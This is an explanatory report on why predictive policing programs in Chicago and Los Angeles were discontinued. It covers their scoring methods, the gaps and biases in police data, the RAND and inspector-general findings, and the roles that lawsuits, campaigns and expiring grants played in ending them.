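# Why predictive policing programs were discontinued, and which oversight exposed their failures

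## What were these programs, and what made them opaque?

Predictive policing means using recorded data to forecast where crime will happen, or who will commit it or suffer it, and directing police accordingly. The idea of using algorithms for this took hold around 2009, and police forces in several countries tried it in many forms. Some used software that marked small squares on a city map for extra patrol. Others kept ranked lists of people they expected to shoot someone or be shot. Many of these programs have since ended, and outsiders found several of the best-known ones hard to examine while they ran.

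Police commanders have long sent extra officers to places they thought were trouble, and by the 1990s criminologists were running controlled trials of hot spots policing, which concentrates patrols on the few blocks where crime clusters. In 2008 William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department, began working with two agencies of the US Justice Department on an approach they called "predictive policing". One of them, the National Institute of Justice, funded seven agencies to develop it in 2009. *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures* (Thomas, 2024) recounts how Laurie Robinson, an assistant attorney general, told the first symposium on the subject that the phrase itself raised privacy questions. When she had mentioned the event to friends, they brought up the film *Minority Report*.

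A 2013 guide from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, became the field's standard text. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, the guide sorted the methods into four groups: forecasting where and when crimes will occur, forecasting who will offend, forecasting who will become a victim, and identifying who committed a past crime, which is more detective work than forecasting. In practice, two types of program emerged, one focused on places and the other on people.

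### From data to score to patrol

A place-based program forecasts where and when crime will happen. *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (National Academies, 2025) summarises a 2024 workshop at which Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, described three early designs. The first borrowed from earthquake science. Certain property crimes seem to set off "aftershocks" nearby, either because the same burglars come back or because the neighbouring houses are easy to enter for the same reason as the first. The software used recent crimes to mark areas of 500 feet by 500 feet where the risk of another was high. PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021, is the best-known product of this type. The second design fed past crimes, the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events into a machine-learning system, which produced colour-coded zones. The third looked for overlapping hazards in the built environment,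 such as a petrol station that stays open late and draws crowds, and suggested changes to the place itself.

A person-based program scores, ranks or lists individuals as likely offenders or victims. The simplest method is a points table. In Los Angeles's Operation LASER, an analyst originally gave a person five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past handgun arrest and a violent crime on their record, plus one point for each qualifying police contact in the last two years. Someone on probation whom police had recorded as a gang member, and who had four such contacts, scored 14. The twelve highest scorers in each police area went on that area's list, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019).

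The Chicago police gave records without names to researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology, who calculated each person's risk of becoming the victim or the offender in a shooting over the next 18 months. The police then matched the results to names and put them on a dashboard that every member of the department could open. In July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020).

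How much of this counts as AI is open to argument. John Hollywood, a RAND researcher, thought it debatable whether the point scoring in Los Angeles, or a similar scheme in Pasco County, Florida, was "true" prediction, since both mixed points with subjective judgment. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who did fieldwork inside the Los Angeles police, counted the points table as data-driven predictive policing. The National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) records both views. The methods differ in where the weights come from. In Los Angeles, people chose them, assigning five points to each item. A regression, the standard statistical method for estimating how strongly several factors go with an outcome, derives them from past cases. A machine-learning system can also find combinations of factors that nobody specified. The term "AI" fits machine learning well, regression loosely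 and the points table hardly at all. But the label is a poor guide to how hard a program is to check, since outsiders cannot check even simple arithmetic if only the police have seen it.

A map or score affects policing only when an officer acts on it. With a place-based program, police usually respond by sending a patrol car, and the time officers spend in the flagged location is called the dosage. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist at Temple University, told the workshop that the police response matters even more than the analytics. His team's experiment in Philadelphia randomly assigned small zones to ordinary policing or one of three responses: telling officers about the forecast, posting a marked car, or posting an unmarked car. This let the researchers compare responses instead of judging the forecast alone.

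Predictions about people led to a wider range of responses. In Chicago, a high score could be one reason an officer visited someone at home, sometimes with a social worker, to offer support. District commanders may also have considered the score when choosing people for a program of tougher prosecution. Los Angeles officers received bulletins with a listed person's photograph, address and vehicles. The bulletin template included a warning that being listed was not, without further facts, grounds to detain anyone.

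### What police records leave out

All of these methods rely on police records, which include a crime only if someone reports it and the police then decide to record it. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives the example of Kensington, where middle-class residents tended to report crimes and have their complaints accepted. Police more often rejected reports from white working-class residents, and people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes.

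The paper defines the reporting rate as the number of reported crimes in the police database divided by the number that occurred. Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries in a month, with a reporting rate of 0.6 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The software receives 60 burglary reports from the first district and 30 from the second. If police assign patrols in proportion to its forecast, the first district gets twice as many as the second, even though both had the same number of burglaries.

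Nobody can observe the true number of crimes, and the nearest substitute is a survey that asks a sample of the public what has happened to them, whether or not they told the police. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports from the official American survey that police heard about 48% of violent victimizations and 30% of property victimizations. The share was 75% for motor vehicle theft and 24% for rape or sexual assault. A forecast of car theft therefore rests on data about most thefts, while a forecast of rape would rest on data about only a quarter or so of cases. The survey is also noisy. The share of robberies reported to police rose from 42% to 73% in a single year, and the statisticians had split the 2024 sample in half to test a new questionnaire. The shares for violent and property crime overall barely changed, so they are safer to rely on.

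Arrest records leave out more crimes than crime reports do, because only some reported crimes lead to an arrest. The share of all crimes that end in arrest equals the share that people report multiplied by the share of reported crimes that lead to an arrest. If people report 48% of violent crimes and police make an arrest in half of those, the arrest rate in police files is 50%, but the real rate is 24%. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) uses victim surveys to correct for this, because police data alone always overstate the chance that a crime leads to arrest.

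Arrest data also omits some kinds of crime more than others. For every crime type that *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) examines, police are less likely to clear a case when the offender was a stranger to the victim, so someone who robs strangers is less likely to show up in arrest data than someone who assaults an acquaintance. Some distortions run in a direction that critics of the police might not expect. The same paper notes that reporting rates are generally higher when the victim is Black, though cooperation with the police may be lower. Because these distortions differ, no single correction factor can remove them all.

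Chicago's models also counted arrests regardless of how the case ended, so someone acquitted in court could have the same score as someone convicted. Some arrests should never have been made. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, use the term "dirty data" for records that police produced during documented periods of biased or unlawful practice. A model trained on those records treats the misconduct as information about crime.

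Designers can avoid part of the problem by choosing their inputs. The earthquake-style software used reports and calls for service but not arrests, and Ratcliffe's team in Philadelphia likewise relied on data from victims. These choices reduce the influence of police discretion, including the loop in which patrols find more crime wherever a forecast has sent them, but they do not account for victims who never call. Researchers trying to measure the bias face the same gap. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models predictive policing in Baltimore, treats the city's database as a complete record of crime while acknowledging that it is not.

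Better data would not settle whether a program is a good idea, because police can misuse an accurate score. Chicago's last model put people into five tiers and estimated that those in the top tier had a 27 to 35% chance of being shot or shooting someone within 18 months. Even if that estimate was exactly right, about two-thirds or more of them would neither be shot nor shoot anyone in that time, and the tier did not separate likely shooters from likely victims. Hollywood described Chicago's list as mainly a list of potential victims, since police solved so few violent crimes that most known participants were the people who got hurt. But it became widely known as a "bad guy list", and an officer who took it that way would be treating a probable victim as a suspect, however accurate the score was.

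### Four kinds of opacity

A program is opaque when outsiders cannot check it. That can happen in at least four ways, and they need different remedies.

Sometimes the public does not know a program exists. The news site 404 Media found that the US Border Patrol was running secretive units that analyse Americans' financial activity, according to a September 2026 account on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page. The units pass leads to local police, who pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime.

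In other cases, the program is known but the supplier keeps its method secret. London's Metropolitan Police commissioned an outside evaluation of its predictive policing trial. *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial* (Bryant, Azhar and colleagues, 2015) had to be published with passages blacked out because they might have identified the companies involved, which had supplied their products free under non-disclosure agreements. The published version therefore doesn't tell readers which products the police tested.

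Police can also acknowledge that a list exists without telling people they are on it, which leaves those people no reason to challenge their scores. Chicago police visited some of the people near the top of their list but kept it largely secret until 2017. The department released a version that year after the Chicago Sun-Times sued, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

The last kind of opacity comes from missing records and can occur without any secrecy. The Justice Department had described the aims of Operation LASER in print in 2012, and the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General found the police open and cooperative when it reviewed the program. It also had the department's database of listed people. Yet for most of the stops and arrests in that database, the inspectors could not clearly tell whether the program had led to them, because the police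 had not kept the records needed to determine this.

Missing records are arguably the hardest of the four kinds of opacity to fix. A reporter can reveal a hidden program, a city can refuse to sign a secrecy clause, and a court can order the release of a list, but none of them can recover a record that nobody made. Before the program starts, someone has to decide what officers must write down.

### Disclosure, diagnosis and discontinuation

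Accounts of how these programs ended often treat three events as one. Disclosure is when people outside the police learn that a program exists and roughly what it does. Diagnosis is when evidence that outsiders can use shows that the program is inaccurate, unlawful or harmful. Discontinuation is the decision to stop using it, whatever reason the police give.

Critical reviews did not always come out before the programs were shut down. In Los Angeles, the public had known about Operation LASER for years when the inspector general published a critical review in March 2019. In April the police chief announced plans to scrap the part that targeted individuals, as Police Magazine (2019) reported, so it is at least reasonable to suspect that the review led to the decision. In Chicago, the police shut the models down on 1 November 2019, twelve weeks before the Office of Inspector General published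 its advisory on 23 January 2020, so the published findings cannot have caused the shutdown. Thomas writes that the city dropped its list after the inspector general raised concerns, and staff may have done so in private, since the review was already under way. An earlier RAND evaluation of the list's first version had not ended the program either. When that study came out, the police replied that they were already using the fifth version.

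Finding out which kind of oversight works therefore means asking separately who revealed a program, who showed that it was failing, and who stopped it. A lawsuit that forces the release of a list may prove nothing about the list's accuracy, and a program can end because its funding ran out. The table lists the main American programs and London's early trial.

| Program | Place | Years of use | What it forecast |
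|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Subject List, then Crime and Victimization Risk Model | Chicago | 2012–2019 | Who would shoot someone or be shot |
| Operation LASER | Los Angeles | 2011–2019 | Who would commit violent or gun crime, and where |
| PredPol | Los Angeles | 2011–2020 | Where and when crime would occur |
| PredPol (later Geolitica) | Plainfield, New Jersey | In use in 2018 | Where and when crime would occur |
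| Prolific offenders list | Pasco County, Florida | From 2011 | Who would go on offending |
| Metropolitan Police trial | London | Evaluated in 2015 | Where crime would occur |

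## Why did Chicago's list of people at risk of shootings last seven years?

Between 2012 and 2019, the Chicago police used six successive models to predict who would shoot someone or be shot. Federal grants of $3.8 million paid for their development. The first five versions produced the Strategic Subject List. The sixth, which the police launched on 9 January 2019, was the Crime and Victimization Risk Model. When outsiders examined one version, the police could answer that they had already replaced it, which helps explain how the program outlasted its first bad review by three years.

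### From a person's associates to a person's record

Version 1 estimated people's risk from their links to homicide victims through shared arrests. It built on an observation by Andrew Papachristos, a Yale sociologist, that committing crimes alongside people involved in violence puts a person at greater risk. *Predictions put into practice*, an evaluation for RAND by Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), describes two types of link. If police arrested Alan and Ben together and Ben was later killed, Alan had a first-degree link to a homicide victim, and anyone else arrested with Alan had a second-degree link. The model counted both types over five years, gave recent links more weight, and fitted a curve on which risk rose faster as links accumulated. For people with many links, the curve put the risk at thousands of times that of the general public. The RAND team thought such figures reflected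 the curve more than real danger, and the designers capped the multiplier at "500+".

Police staff then edited the results by hand. The plan was to list the top 20 scorers in each of the city's 22 districts, plus everyone who scored 500 or more, but headquarters staff also drew on their own intelligence. So the 426 people on the list of 26 March 2013 were not simply the 426 highest scorers.

By version 5, the designers at the Illinois Institute of Technology had decided that a person's own recent record mattered more. That version used eight inputs: the number of times someone had been a shooting victim, the number of times they had been a victim of aggravated assault or battery, arrests for violence, arrests for weapons, arrests for drugs, age at the latest arrest, whether their involvement in crime was rising or falling, and gang affiliation. Version 6 dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation.

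The university scored records without names. This protected privacy during the research, but it also left the formula at the university, which mattered when the money ran out.

Everyone whom police had arrested in the previous four years received a score, even if the arrest was for a nonviolent offense such as speeding, but a person with a gunshot wound and no arrest did not. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, police explained that arrestees have a permanent identification number and victims do not. Excluding people without arrests left a large gap in a model that mostly identified potential victims. In the year that RAND studied, 85 of Chicago's 405 homicide victims had no criminal record, so a model limited to arrestees could not have flagged them.

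### What happened to the first 426 people

The police would not choose people for the list at random, so RAND could not run a true experiment. But the hand editing had left off some people who scored as high as people on it. Saunders and colleagues built a comparison group from 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim and were not on the list. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, sex, race, arrests, police contacts and risk score. The weighted group provided about as much statistical information as an unweighted sample of 273 people. The team then followed both groups for a year.

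People on the list were neither more nor less likely than the matched group to become victims of a shooting or a homicide. The only clear difference was that they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That figure should be treated with caution because it rests on nine people from the list and five from the matched group. The team also tested five outcomes, and if the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in twenty.

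If the difference is real, the extra police attention may have provoked violence. The police gave RAND another explanation, that detectives investigating a shooting looked first at the list. RAND tried to test the two explanations by checking whether the shootings came before or after the list, but it had dates for only five of the nine arrests. It favoured the second explanation but could not rule out the first. If the second is right, a list meant to prevent shootings helped police solve them instead, and people the model had flagged as potential victims became the first suspects.

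The list did not change the citywide trend either, as homicides were already falling before the police had it. They fell by about four a month after its launch, but the researchers found a similar or larger fall when they pretended that the list had started in any month from October 2012 to March 2013.

People on version 1 of the list were more than 200 times as likely to die by homicide as residents with no criminal record. But only three of the year's 405 victims were on the list, and more than 99% of the people on it were not killed. A very high relative risk can still be a low absolute risk, which makes it hard to know what an officer should do about any one person.

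Headquarters offered little help with this. The researchers interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and watched 48 presentations at the department's management meetings, more than two-thirds of which did not mention the list. Most districts chose to have more contact with the people named, but had no instructions on what to say to them. John Hollywood, one of the evaluators, said that as many as 11 violence-reduction efforts were under way at the time and "the list just got lost", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. RAND's result is therefore good evidence that the pilot did not reduce violence, but it cannot show whether better use of the same predictions would have done so.

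### The police reply

The study appeared online on 12 August 2016, and five days later the Chicago Police Department responded with a news release, *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). The department correctly noted that RAND had tested what police did with the predictions and had not assessed the model's accuracy. It also called the findings outdated because it now used version 5, which it described as more than three times as accurate as the version RAND had reviewed. It said "repeated quantitative evaluations" had shown very accurate results.

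Other evidence casts doubt on this defence. The Chicago Office of Inspector General later found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5. Saunders and colleagues report that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a great improvement, but the figure came from the model's designers. The police release also stated that the model did not use gang membership, but the inspector general lists gang affiliation among the inputs to version 5.

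In August 2016, the police told the public that the new version had made RAND's findings irrelevant. After that month, nobody updated the scores until January 2019.

### What the Sun-Times obtained

Until 2017 the public could not tell how many people were on the list. In May 2016 Eddie Johnson, the police superintendent, blamed much of the city's violence on about 1,300 people on it. *More on CPD's "strategic subject list"* (Miller, 2016) quotes a report in which Johnson said that about 78% of one weekend's homicide victims, and 84% of the wounded, were on the list. If "the list" meant those 1,300 people, it predicted victims remarkably well, but the percentages were ordinary if it meant everyone with a score, since RAND had found that 79% of homicide victims in its study year had a criminal history.

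The Chicago Sun-Times requested the data under freedom of information law and, after a long legal fight, obtained a version without names in May 2017. *Police Assign 'Heat Score' To 398,000 People To Track Violence* (Ali, 2017) reported that the data covered more than 398,000 people and that the police used it to build the smaller list Johnson had talked about. *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* (Posadas, 2017), an analysis of the released scores for the research group Upturn, counted 287,404 people with a score above 250, the level at which a police spokesman had said people came onto the department's radar. That threshold included 72% of everyone in the data, or about 24 people for every officer in the department, so officers could hardly have used it to decide where to concentrate.

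Posadas also reverse-engineered the scores from the inputs and found that age explained roughly 89% of the variation. Younger people scored higher, and most of the other inputs changed scores comparatively little. Young people are more often involved in shootings, so this does not make the scores wrong. But it suggests that much of the system's output was something any police officer already knew, and that, apart from getting older, people who stayed out of trouble could do little to lower their scores.

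A Sun-Times analysis found that many people on the list had never been charged with a violent crime or gun possession, the Associated Press reported. Of the 153 people at the greatest predicted risk, 20 had no arrests for guns or violence, according to a Sun-Times passage quoted by the firearms blog The Truth About Guns. Being shot also raised a person's score, and the model did not distinguish between victims and shooters, so these cases may not be the errors critics took them for. They do undercut officials' description of the list as a roster of the people driving the violence.

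Posadas probably misread the data when she counted 133,474 people who had never been arrested, a finding that would contradict the police account of who received a score. The inputs she lists cover only arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, so someone arrested for shoplifting would have zeros in all three. Another input was age at the latest arrest, which someone who had never been arrested would not have. The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, the official notice for the dataset, also describes it as a listing of arrest data.

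The claim in some accounts that more than half of Chicago's young Black men had a score is best treated as unconfirmed, because neither Posadas's analysis nor the inspector general's advisory includes such a figure. The evaluators recorded that 77% of the 426 people on the first list were African-American. The share was 77.5% among people who had links to a homicide victim but were left off, so selection from that pool did not create the imbalance. The pool came from arrests, and the inspector general noted that the demographics of everyone with a score matched those of arrests in the city. The model did not use race, as the police said, but leaving race out could not remove a disparity that was already in the arrest records.

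The release unintentionally helped researchers study a separate gang database that the police did not publish. The Policing in Chicago Research Group's *Chicago Gang Database* (2017) used the release's column on gang affiliation as the best available evidence on that database.

The police still refused to say how much weight each input carried, as Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago police department defends use of watch list* noted, and the Sun-Times and others sued again for the formula. Some of what the public believed about daily practice was also wrong, and nobody could have corrected it from a single spreadsheet. Posadas wrote in June 2017 that the police recalculated scores every day, but they had not done so for ten months. She also understood that officers were under orders to keep scores out of police reports, but they had been writing them into arrest reports since March 2015.

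### What the inspector general found inside the department

The Chicago Office of Inspector General had access that reporters lacked. Its staff interviewed police officers and the model's lead designer, and read training material, internal emails and arrest reports. Its January 2020 advisory is mostly about how the police ran the system.

The most damaging finding is that officers could still open expired scores on their dashboards. Each score was a forecast for the next 18 months, so a score from August 2016 had expired by about February 2018, but it remained available for another 11 months. All 399,412 scores on file in July 2018 had expired. Because the scores were not updated during that time, people arrested since the last calculation had no score, and people who had stayed out of trouble kept their old one.

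Many of the people using the scores did not understand them. The only training material for commanders dated from version 3 and described an input that version 5 no longer used. Two commanders knew of no formal training. In the version 5 data, 16.3% of people were confirmed gang members, but one district commander estimated that about 95% were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer believed that all of them were. Even allowing for the looser category of "associates", these officers wrongly took a high score to mean that a person belonged to a gang.

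The Cook County Sheriff's Office had been able to see the scores under a signed agreement since July 2015, although senior technical staff told the inspectors that no outside agency could. Emails to the mayor's office about shootings sometimes included whether a victim or offender had a score, and prosecutors received some records that contained scores. Staff at these agencies said they had no guidelines for using the scores. The senior technical staff may have been mistaken, but that would mean the department did not know who was receiving its scores.

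The inspectors also described how an arrest without a conviction could harm someone later. It could raise the person's score, and a high score could prompt one of the home visits, which the police called "custom notifications". Under a police order, someone who had received a visit might face harsher charges after a later arrest. In their advisory, the inspectors recommended that any future model treat arrests and convictions differently, but they took no position on whether arrests help predict shootings.

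The advisory called the scores "unreliable", but explained in a footnote that it meant they were not an adequate basis for police operations. The inspectors had not tested statistically whether high scorers were more likely to be involved in shootings, and it seems no other outsider had either. Hollywood's slides for the National Academies workshop label the performance of version 6 as self-reported, so the risk estimate for its top tier had not been independently confirmed. There is strong evidence that the program was badly managed but little that its scores were inaccurate, because nobody had collected the data needed to determine whether the later models worked.

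### Who or what ended it

| Event | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First use | August 2012 | Police deployed version 1, and 426 people were on the list by March 2013 |
| Disclosure | By 2014 in part, then May 2017 | Press reports described the list, and police later released scores without names |
| Diagnosis | August 2016 and January 2020 | RAND found no fall in violence, and the inspector general found stale data and poor controls |
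| Discontinuation | August to November 2019 | Police told the inspector general of their plan to stop, and shut the models down on 1 November |

The audit's advisory was published too late to have ended the program, though it is often credited with doing so. The review behind the advisory might have played a part. Its file number suggests that it began in 2018, and the inspectors were in contact with the sheriff's office by April 2019. Police leaders therefore had months to see that criticism was coming, but no document shows that this changed their minds.

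The police gave a different reason, with a spokesman saying they had decided to end the program after RAND reviewed it in 2019, according to the Associated Press's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*. The RAND researchers had concluded that the model might be able to identify people at higher risk, but that its scores went out of date quickly and took a lot of work to maintain. RAND's report, *Real-Time Crime Centers in Chicago* (Agniel, Woods and colleagues, 2019), is dated 3 December, a month after the shutdown, though RAND could have shared its conclusions earlier. In Hollywood's slides, however, the police first stopped work on the new model and then asked RAND to evaluate their crime centres instead.

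Andrew Ferguson, the law professor, told the workshop that community organising was essential to ending the program, according to the National Academies. Years of public criticism surely made the list harder to defend. When the advisory appeared, the ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, argued that the police should never have used the models. But critics had been saying the same since at least 2014, so their criticism does not explain why the police stopped in 2019.

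Chicago's list lasted seven years because federal grants paid for it. The last grant, already extended by a year, ended on 30 September 2019. In January of that year the police had no plan for running the model without the grant or the university, and in August they still did not have a copy of the algorithm. To continue alone, they would have needed to get a copy and find staff to run it. On 21 November, three weeks after the shutdown, they told the inspector general that they expected to receive the algorithm the following week.

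Outside funding probably also helped the program last so long. While federal grants covered the development, the police did not have to choose between the model and other spending from their own budget, and a poor evaluation had few consequences for them. The criticism may well have influenced their decision not to pay for the program themselves once the grant ended. But the department did not treat the program as a failure. It told the inspector general that it might build similar models in future, and it intended to present the ones it had just shut down as examples for other police forces.

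## What did auditors find in Los Angeles's program for repeat offenders?

The Los Angeles formula fit into a two-page checklist, whereas Chicago's police did not have a copy of theirs. The auditors found that many Los Angeles police stations did not follow the checklist.

Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) combined the Chronic Offender Program, which listed people, with a component that marked zones for extra patrols. The police designed it with a consultancy, Justice & Security Strategies, using federal grants of about $900,000. They started both parts in September 2011 in Newton, one of the city's most violent districts, and by 2018 had extended LASER to 16 of their 21 areas. The designers compared it to laser surgery, in which a doctor removes a tumour with little harm to surrounding tissue.

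### How a person got onto the list

Analysts in each area read the day's arrest reports, crime reports and field interview cards, the forms officers fill in after stopping someone. If a person seemed active in violent crime, the analyst searched that person's history with software from the data company Palantir and calculated a point score. Under the original rules, four items were worth 5 points each and every "quality" police contact was worth 1.

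The Los Angeles Police Department's two-page checklist, *Chronic Offenders* (2017), changed the scoring of handgun arrests and violent crime, which had each counted only once. Analysts now gave a person 5 points for every violent-crime arrest in the previous two years and 5 for every incident in that period in which the person used a gun.

Daniel, a hypothetical man, is on probation and has no gang record. Seven years ago, police arrested him for a robbery with a handgun. In the last two years, they have arrested him three times for assaults that didn't involve a gun and recorded four quality contacts with him.

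| Item | Original rules | 2017 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gang membership | 0 | 0 |
| Parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 (old handgun arrest) | 0 (nothing in two years) |
| Violent crime | 5 (on his record) | 15 (three recent arrests) |
| Quality contacts | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 19 | 24 |

Without the three recent arrests, Daniel would still score 19 under the original rules but only 9 under the new ones. The Appeal's *The LAPD Has a New Surveillance Formula, Powered by Palantir* described the 2017 version as more expansive, which is true for people with several recent arrests, but the new rules gave lower scores to people whose violence was further in the past.

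Under the original rules, the four 5-point items added up to at most 20, so any points above that came from police contacts. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *The Los Angeles Smart Policing Initiative*, written by the program's designers, the top scorer in Newton had 31 points and the top ten all had more than 25. The top scorer therefore got at least 11 points from police contacts, and the others in the top ten got at least six each, so rank near the top of the list depended heavily on how often officers had stopped someone.

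Each of the 12 highest scorers in an area was the subject of a bulletin, and analysts kept five to ten people in reserve to replace anyone who went to jail. An area therefore always had a dozen "chronic offenders", even if few violent people lived there. The checklist suggested sending these people letters, knocking on their doors and checking for warrants. Patrol officers who saw them "may stop them, do a field interview, and let them go, if appropriate".

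Such an interview could earn the person another point and so keep them on the list, which made further stops more likely. "If they don't get stopped, they stop being on the list," Dennis Kato, a deputy chief, told The Intercept (2018), adding that he did not think the system was ideal.

### The evidence for expanding it

The case for expanding LASER citywide was based on results from the Newton division. The program's designers compared crime trends there with those in 18 other divisions. After the program began, Newton had about five fewer violent crimes a month than expected from its earlier trend, while the other divisions had no similar drop. In a later summary, the consultancy reported that homicides in Newton fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012.

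These results cover one district and roughly the program's first year. The firm that produced them had helped design the program and received about $413,000 of the grant money. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy grades studies of police tactics in its *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix*. It rates the chronic offender component of a 2013 paper by two of the program's designers as "no evidence of effect". The inspector general's staff looked for later studies of LASER in Newton or anywhere else and found none.

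The police had not decided what would count as success. By August 2012 they had arrested 87 of the first 124 people on the list at least once. Those arrests were a success if the program aimed to remove offenders from the neighbourhood, as its designers originally intended, but many were failures if it aimed to deter people from further crime, as later documents suggest.

### From a records request to an audit

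The Justice Department had published the original formula in 2012, but outsiders knew little about how the police applied it. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group formed in 2011 to oppose police intelligence files on people's everyday behaviour, requested records in 2017. It sued in early 2018 after the police largely ignored its requests, according to CBS News' *LAPD not giving up on data-driven policing*. The lawsuit made the 2017 checklist public.

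In May 2018 the coalition released the documents with its own report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, which drew on focus groups and a survey of 300 residents. In the survey, 76% said police never stopped them and 2% reported at least 11 stops a week. That 2% is six people, so the survey is weak evidence of how common such treatment was. The checklist was much stronger evidence because the police had written it themselves.

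The coalition wanted to abolish these programs and said that its report did not seek more "transparency" or "oversight". But MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime* reported that the coalition also asked the inspector general for a review. The Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the department, held a special hearing on 24 July 2018, where the coalition, the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California and police commanders spoke.

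On 14 August the commissioners voted unanimously for an audit. Commissioner Cynthia McClain-Hill also won approval for a separate review of the bulletins, and said she was "of the mind that they should be discontinued", according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Officials Promise Review of Tech-Based Policing Methods*.

The police suspended the Chronic Offender Program that same month without telling the public. As recently as May, Kato had expected the whole city to be using LASER by early 2019. An organiser from the coalition learned of the suspension when the audit came out the following March. The police stopped issuing bulletins before the inspectors reported anything, so the campaign and the hearing are the most likely causes of the suspension.

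### What the inspectors found

Staff from the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General visited eight areas, two in each of the city's four bureaus, and analysed the database as it stood when the police suspended it. They sorted 2,250 database entries about listed people and checked 101 files closely. For most areas, they picked the two highest and three lowest scorers among active cases. This selection was a sensible way to look for errors, but it could not show how common they were.

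Two of the eight areas did not use the point system. Five took names from informal referrals by officers, and three of those five calculated points only to enter the person in the database. Three areas listed people whose arrests were all for property crime, although the program was meant to reduce gun violence. One area told patrol officers to try to contact listed people every day, and two did no follow-up.

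The written rules allowed much of this. They did not define a violent crime, a gang member or a "quality contact," which staff said meant a field interview card about an incident involving a gun. The inspectors also found no guidance on arrests that prosecutors had rejected. If prosecutors had rejected Daniel's three assault cases, one analyst might have counted them and scored him 24, while another left them out and scored him 9. The checklist said stops should be constitutional and legal "in many situations," but the inspectors pointed out that the law requires this in all situations.

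The database listed 637 people. Of these, 234 were marked active and 112 had a score of zero. The inspectors thought the zeros appeared because some areas had skipped the scoring, so a zero did not mean a clean record. The coalition later wrote, in *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, that a fifth of the people listed had no prior arrests or police contact. The inspectors reported no such figure, but zero scores made up 18% of the database, so the coalition may have read missing scores as clean records.

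Only 255 people had scores broken down by item. Of those, 34 had no violent-crime arrests and 78 had one, together 44% of the group. About half of the 255 had no gun-related arrests. News reports, including Government Technology's *LAPD to Halt Some Data Programs After Critical Audit*, applied the 44% to all the chronic offenders.

The 44% figure reflects only arrests from the last two years. The inspectors calculated the number of arrests by dividing each person's points by five, and under the 2017 rules older arrests earned no points. A man with five robbery arrests from ten years ago would appear to have none. The figure is therefore good evidence that the list often missed its target, which the checklist described as "the most active violent chronic offenders", but it does not show that nearly half of these people had little violence in their past.

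The program seems to have changed little for most of the people listed. The database had no updates for 192 of them. Officers who went looking for someone to check or talk to failed to find the person about 70% of the time. Among the 14 people with the most entries, the inspectors could attribute only 12 face-to-face contacts to the program. They also connected one misconduct complaint and one lower-level use of force to the program.

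These findings weaken the coalition's claim of relentless pursuit. But for about half of the entries, the inspectors could not tell whether the program had prompted the contact, so the true number may be higher. Complaints are also a poor measure, because four of the eight areas sent no letters and people rarely complain about a list they don't know exists.

### Parked cars in the patrol zones

Analysts drew the LASER zones by mapping past gun crime and putting a box around the densest clusters. Commanders could then change the boundaries. There were 40 zones in December 2018. Location devices in police cars recorded 138,498 hours inside the zones that year.

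Just over half of those hours came from empty, parked cars. The police argued that a parked patrol car also deters crime, which is plausible on a shopping street. But three areas had a zone that included a police building, so cars in the police's own car parks counted towards the hours. The inspectors estimated that these cars contributed up to about a third of the year's total.

The inspectors excluded those three areas' parked hours and compared the remaining dosage with crime. Between 2017 and 2018, violent crime fell 5% inside the zones and 4% outside them. In the first quarter of 2018, dosage was 23% higher than a year earlier and violent crime in the zones was 2% lower. In the last quarter, dosage was 17% lower, but crime was down 9%. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven of 13 areas and the same or worse in six, which is about what one would expect if the patrols made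 no difference. The inspectors could not control for other influences on crime, so these results do not prove that the patrols failed.

The coalition has also written that police killed six men and boys in or around LASER zones during six months of 2016. The zones covered places with a lot of gun crime, so that number alone cannot show that the program contributed to the deaths. The inspectors searched only for uses of force involving people on the list.

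### Was the list biased?

The database had no field for race, so the inspectors looked up each active person's race. Of these people, 53% were Latino, 31% Black and 15% white. Among the department's 82,808 arrests for violent crimes from 2012 to 2018, the shares were 49%, 34% and 12%. The close match suggests that the program added little racial disparity beyond what was already in violent-crime arrests.

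In a later essay, the coalition said nearly half of the people targeted were Black, well above the inspectors' 31%. The two figures may cover different groups, since the inspectors did not report the race of the 403 inactive people.

As with Chicago's scores, the comparison cannot show whether the arrests were fair, because a list built from biased arrests would match them just as closely. The city's population, which is about 9% Black, is not a neutral benchmark either, because comparing the list with it assumes that every group commits violent crime at the same rate.

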